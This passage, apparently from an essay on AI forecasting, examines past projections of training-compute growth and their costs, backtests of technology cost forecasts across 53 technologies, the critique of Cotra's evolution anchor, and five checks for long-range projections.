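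Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the projection with a doubling time of 3.4 months. On that trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would need a little over 9 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $450 million. The cost would pass the Apollo programme's annual share of American output in October 2024 and all of American output in June 2026. If the price of computation halved every two years, the last date would be only 11 months later. They expected the trend to break within two to three years and thought it might already have broken.

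Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would end. If it had continued, the largest training run of December 2026 would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, about 3,000 times the likely size of the largest run this year. In 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee that he expected the trend to last another five years. That would have led to a run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2023, but the first known model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025.

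However, the trend ended well below either ceiling. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used only about a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. The original estimate of the trend was also too high. Using more data, Epoch AI found that training compute had doubled every six months since deep learning began, which is fourfold growth a year instead of nearly twelvefold. Lohn and Musser put the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million. If compute grew fourfold a year from there and prices stayed constant, a training run would cost as much as the entire annual economic output of the United States in about 2032 instead of 2026.

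Their ceilings were based on budgets at the time, and budgets have since risen enormously. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, two and a half times Carey's limit for a company. By the start of that year, AI companies were building single data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). Training runs are still much cheaper than the data centres that host them. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13.25 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, on one model, and no known run has cost nearly that much.

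They also warned that a shortage of chips could make computing more expensive. But performance per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, and production has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its quarterly shipments of computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. That is a tenth of the capacity that all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

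One warning of this kind has not yet been tested. A commenter on the critique of Cotra's report, who works in the chip industry, points out that the cost of an advanced chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. At those rates, one factory would cost a full year of world output by about 2080. Another reader replied that each new factory also produces far more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That is true, but a manufacturer still has to pay for a whole factory. If each generation of chips needs a more expensive one, that expense could stop progress long before hardware reaches a physical limit.

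### Tests on 53 technologies

A single forecast can succeed by luck, so the best evidence on extrapolation comes from testing one method on many technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that showed a clear improvement. They fitted a trend to the five yearly changes in cost before each possible past date, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

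They treated cost as a random walk with a trend. Its logarithm falls by a fixed amount each year, plus a random shock that later years do not reverse. The variance of the forecast error is then:

variance = K^2 × c × (τ + τ^2 / m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from accumulated shocks, and the second comes from error in estimating the trend. The second term is larger when τ exceeds m. The factor c allows for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. With the carry-over that best fits Farmer and Lafond's data, c is between 1.7 and 1.9 for the cases below.

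For transistors, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year, and K was 0.24. With 37 yearly changes and a forecast 100 years ahead, the term in brackets is 370. The standard deviation is therefore 0.24 × √(1.88 × 370), or 6.3 in natural logarithms. Dividing by 2.303 converts this to 2.7 orders of magnitude. The table gives results for other horizons and for a trend fitted to only six yearly changes.

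| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost, orders of magnitude | Standard deviation, 37 changes | Standard deviation, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 2.7 | 5.8 |

A good fit over six years cannot validate a projection over generations. Good and bad models give similar forecasts over six years, because the likely error is only about half an order of magnitude. If a trend fitted to six years of data is extended over a century, the likely error is more than half the gap to the evolution anchor, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the actual error is larger.

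Forecasts over a century would probably have even larger errors than these. Farmer and Lafond's main results stop at 20 years, and towards the end of that range progress tended to be slower than forecast. Including longer forecasts made very little difference, but none of their records spans a century. They excluded technologies that had not improved, such as nuclear power, and a forecaster cannot know in advance which technologies will stop improving. They also suggest that a steady exponential describes computing well only over 50 years or less. The formula also includes no physical limits, so it projects a fall in transistor costs of almost 22 orders of magnitude whether or not such a fall is physically possible.

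Other forecasting methods are not clearly better. Wright's law relates cost to the number of units ever produced, whereas Moore's law relates it to time. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison by Nagy and colleagues, in which Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement adds little confidence.

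When production grows steadily, both laws predict the same costs, so backtests on ordinary growth cannot show which is right. Their predictions would differ for a very large investment programme. If a government suddenly bought ten times as many chips, Wright's law would predict cheaper chips as a result, while Moore's law would predict no effect on cost.

### Does the model only restate Moore's law?

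The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model depended on the assumption that Moore's law continues. On this view, if it does continue, there will eventually be enough compute for AI, even if the method is as wasteful as simulating all of animal evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that Cotra's model is useful because it calculates a date given those assumptions. He adds that AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law fails, so the assumption did not matter much.

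This is a good reply if AI needs a few more orders of magnitude of compute, but it fails for a gap as large as the evolution anchor's. In Cotra's projection, cheaper hardware supplies 6.4 of the 9.7 orders of magnitude gained by 2100. If FLOP per dollar stayed at its 2025 level, her formulas would put the largest run in 2100 at 9 × 10^29 FLOP, 11 orders of magnitude short of the anchor. A forecaster can reasonably ignore a meteor strike because it is unlikely, but rapid hardware progress will probably end within a century, and the answer depends mostly on when.

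Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model, and mentioned her thin evidence on algorithms almost in passing. Alexander accepts this point because the parameter for algorithms caused most of the error.

### Checks for a long-range projection

These cases suggest five checks that a reader can make with a calculator:

- Units. Find out which operations and costs a figure includes. Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's A100 chip gave only 5% more FLOP/s per dollar than the V100 at 32-bit precision, while Cotra counted it as two to three times better for AI.
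- Backtest. Start the projection at an earlier date and compare it with what happened. The superforecasters' figures for 2024 failed this test within a year.
- Sensitivity. Vary every input, above all the ones with the least research behind them. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress would have revealed the weakest point in Cotra's forecast.
- Affordability. Convert the projected compute into money and compare it with total output. This showed Lohn and Musser that the trend could not last until 2026, although it could not show how much companies would be willing to spend.
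- Physical ceiling. Convert the compute into energy as well. If FLOP per dollar improved as fast as the transistor trend for a century, it would gain almost 22 orders of magnitude, but at today's electricity price the Landauer limit allows at most 8.5.
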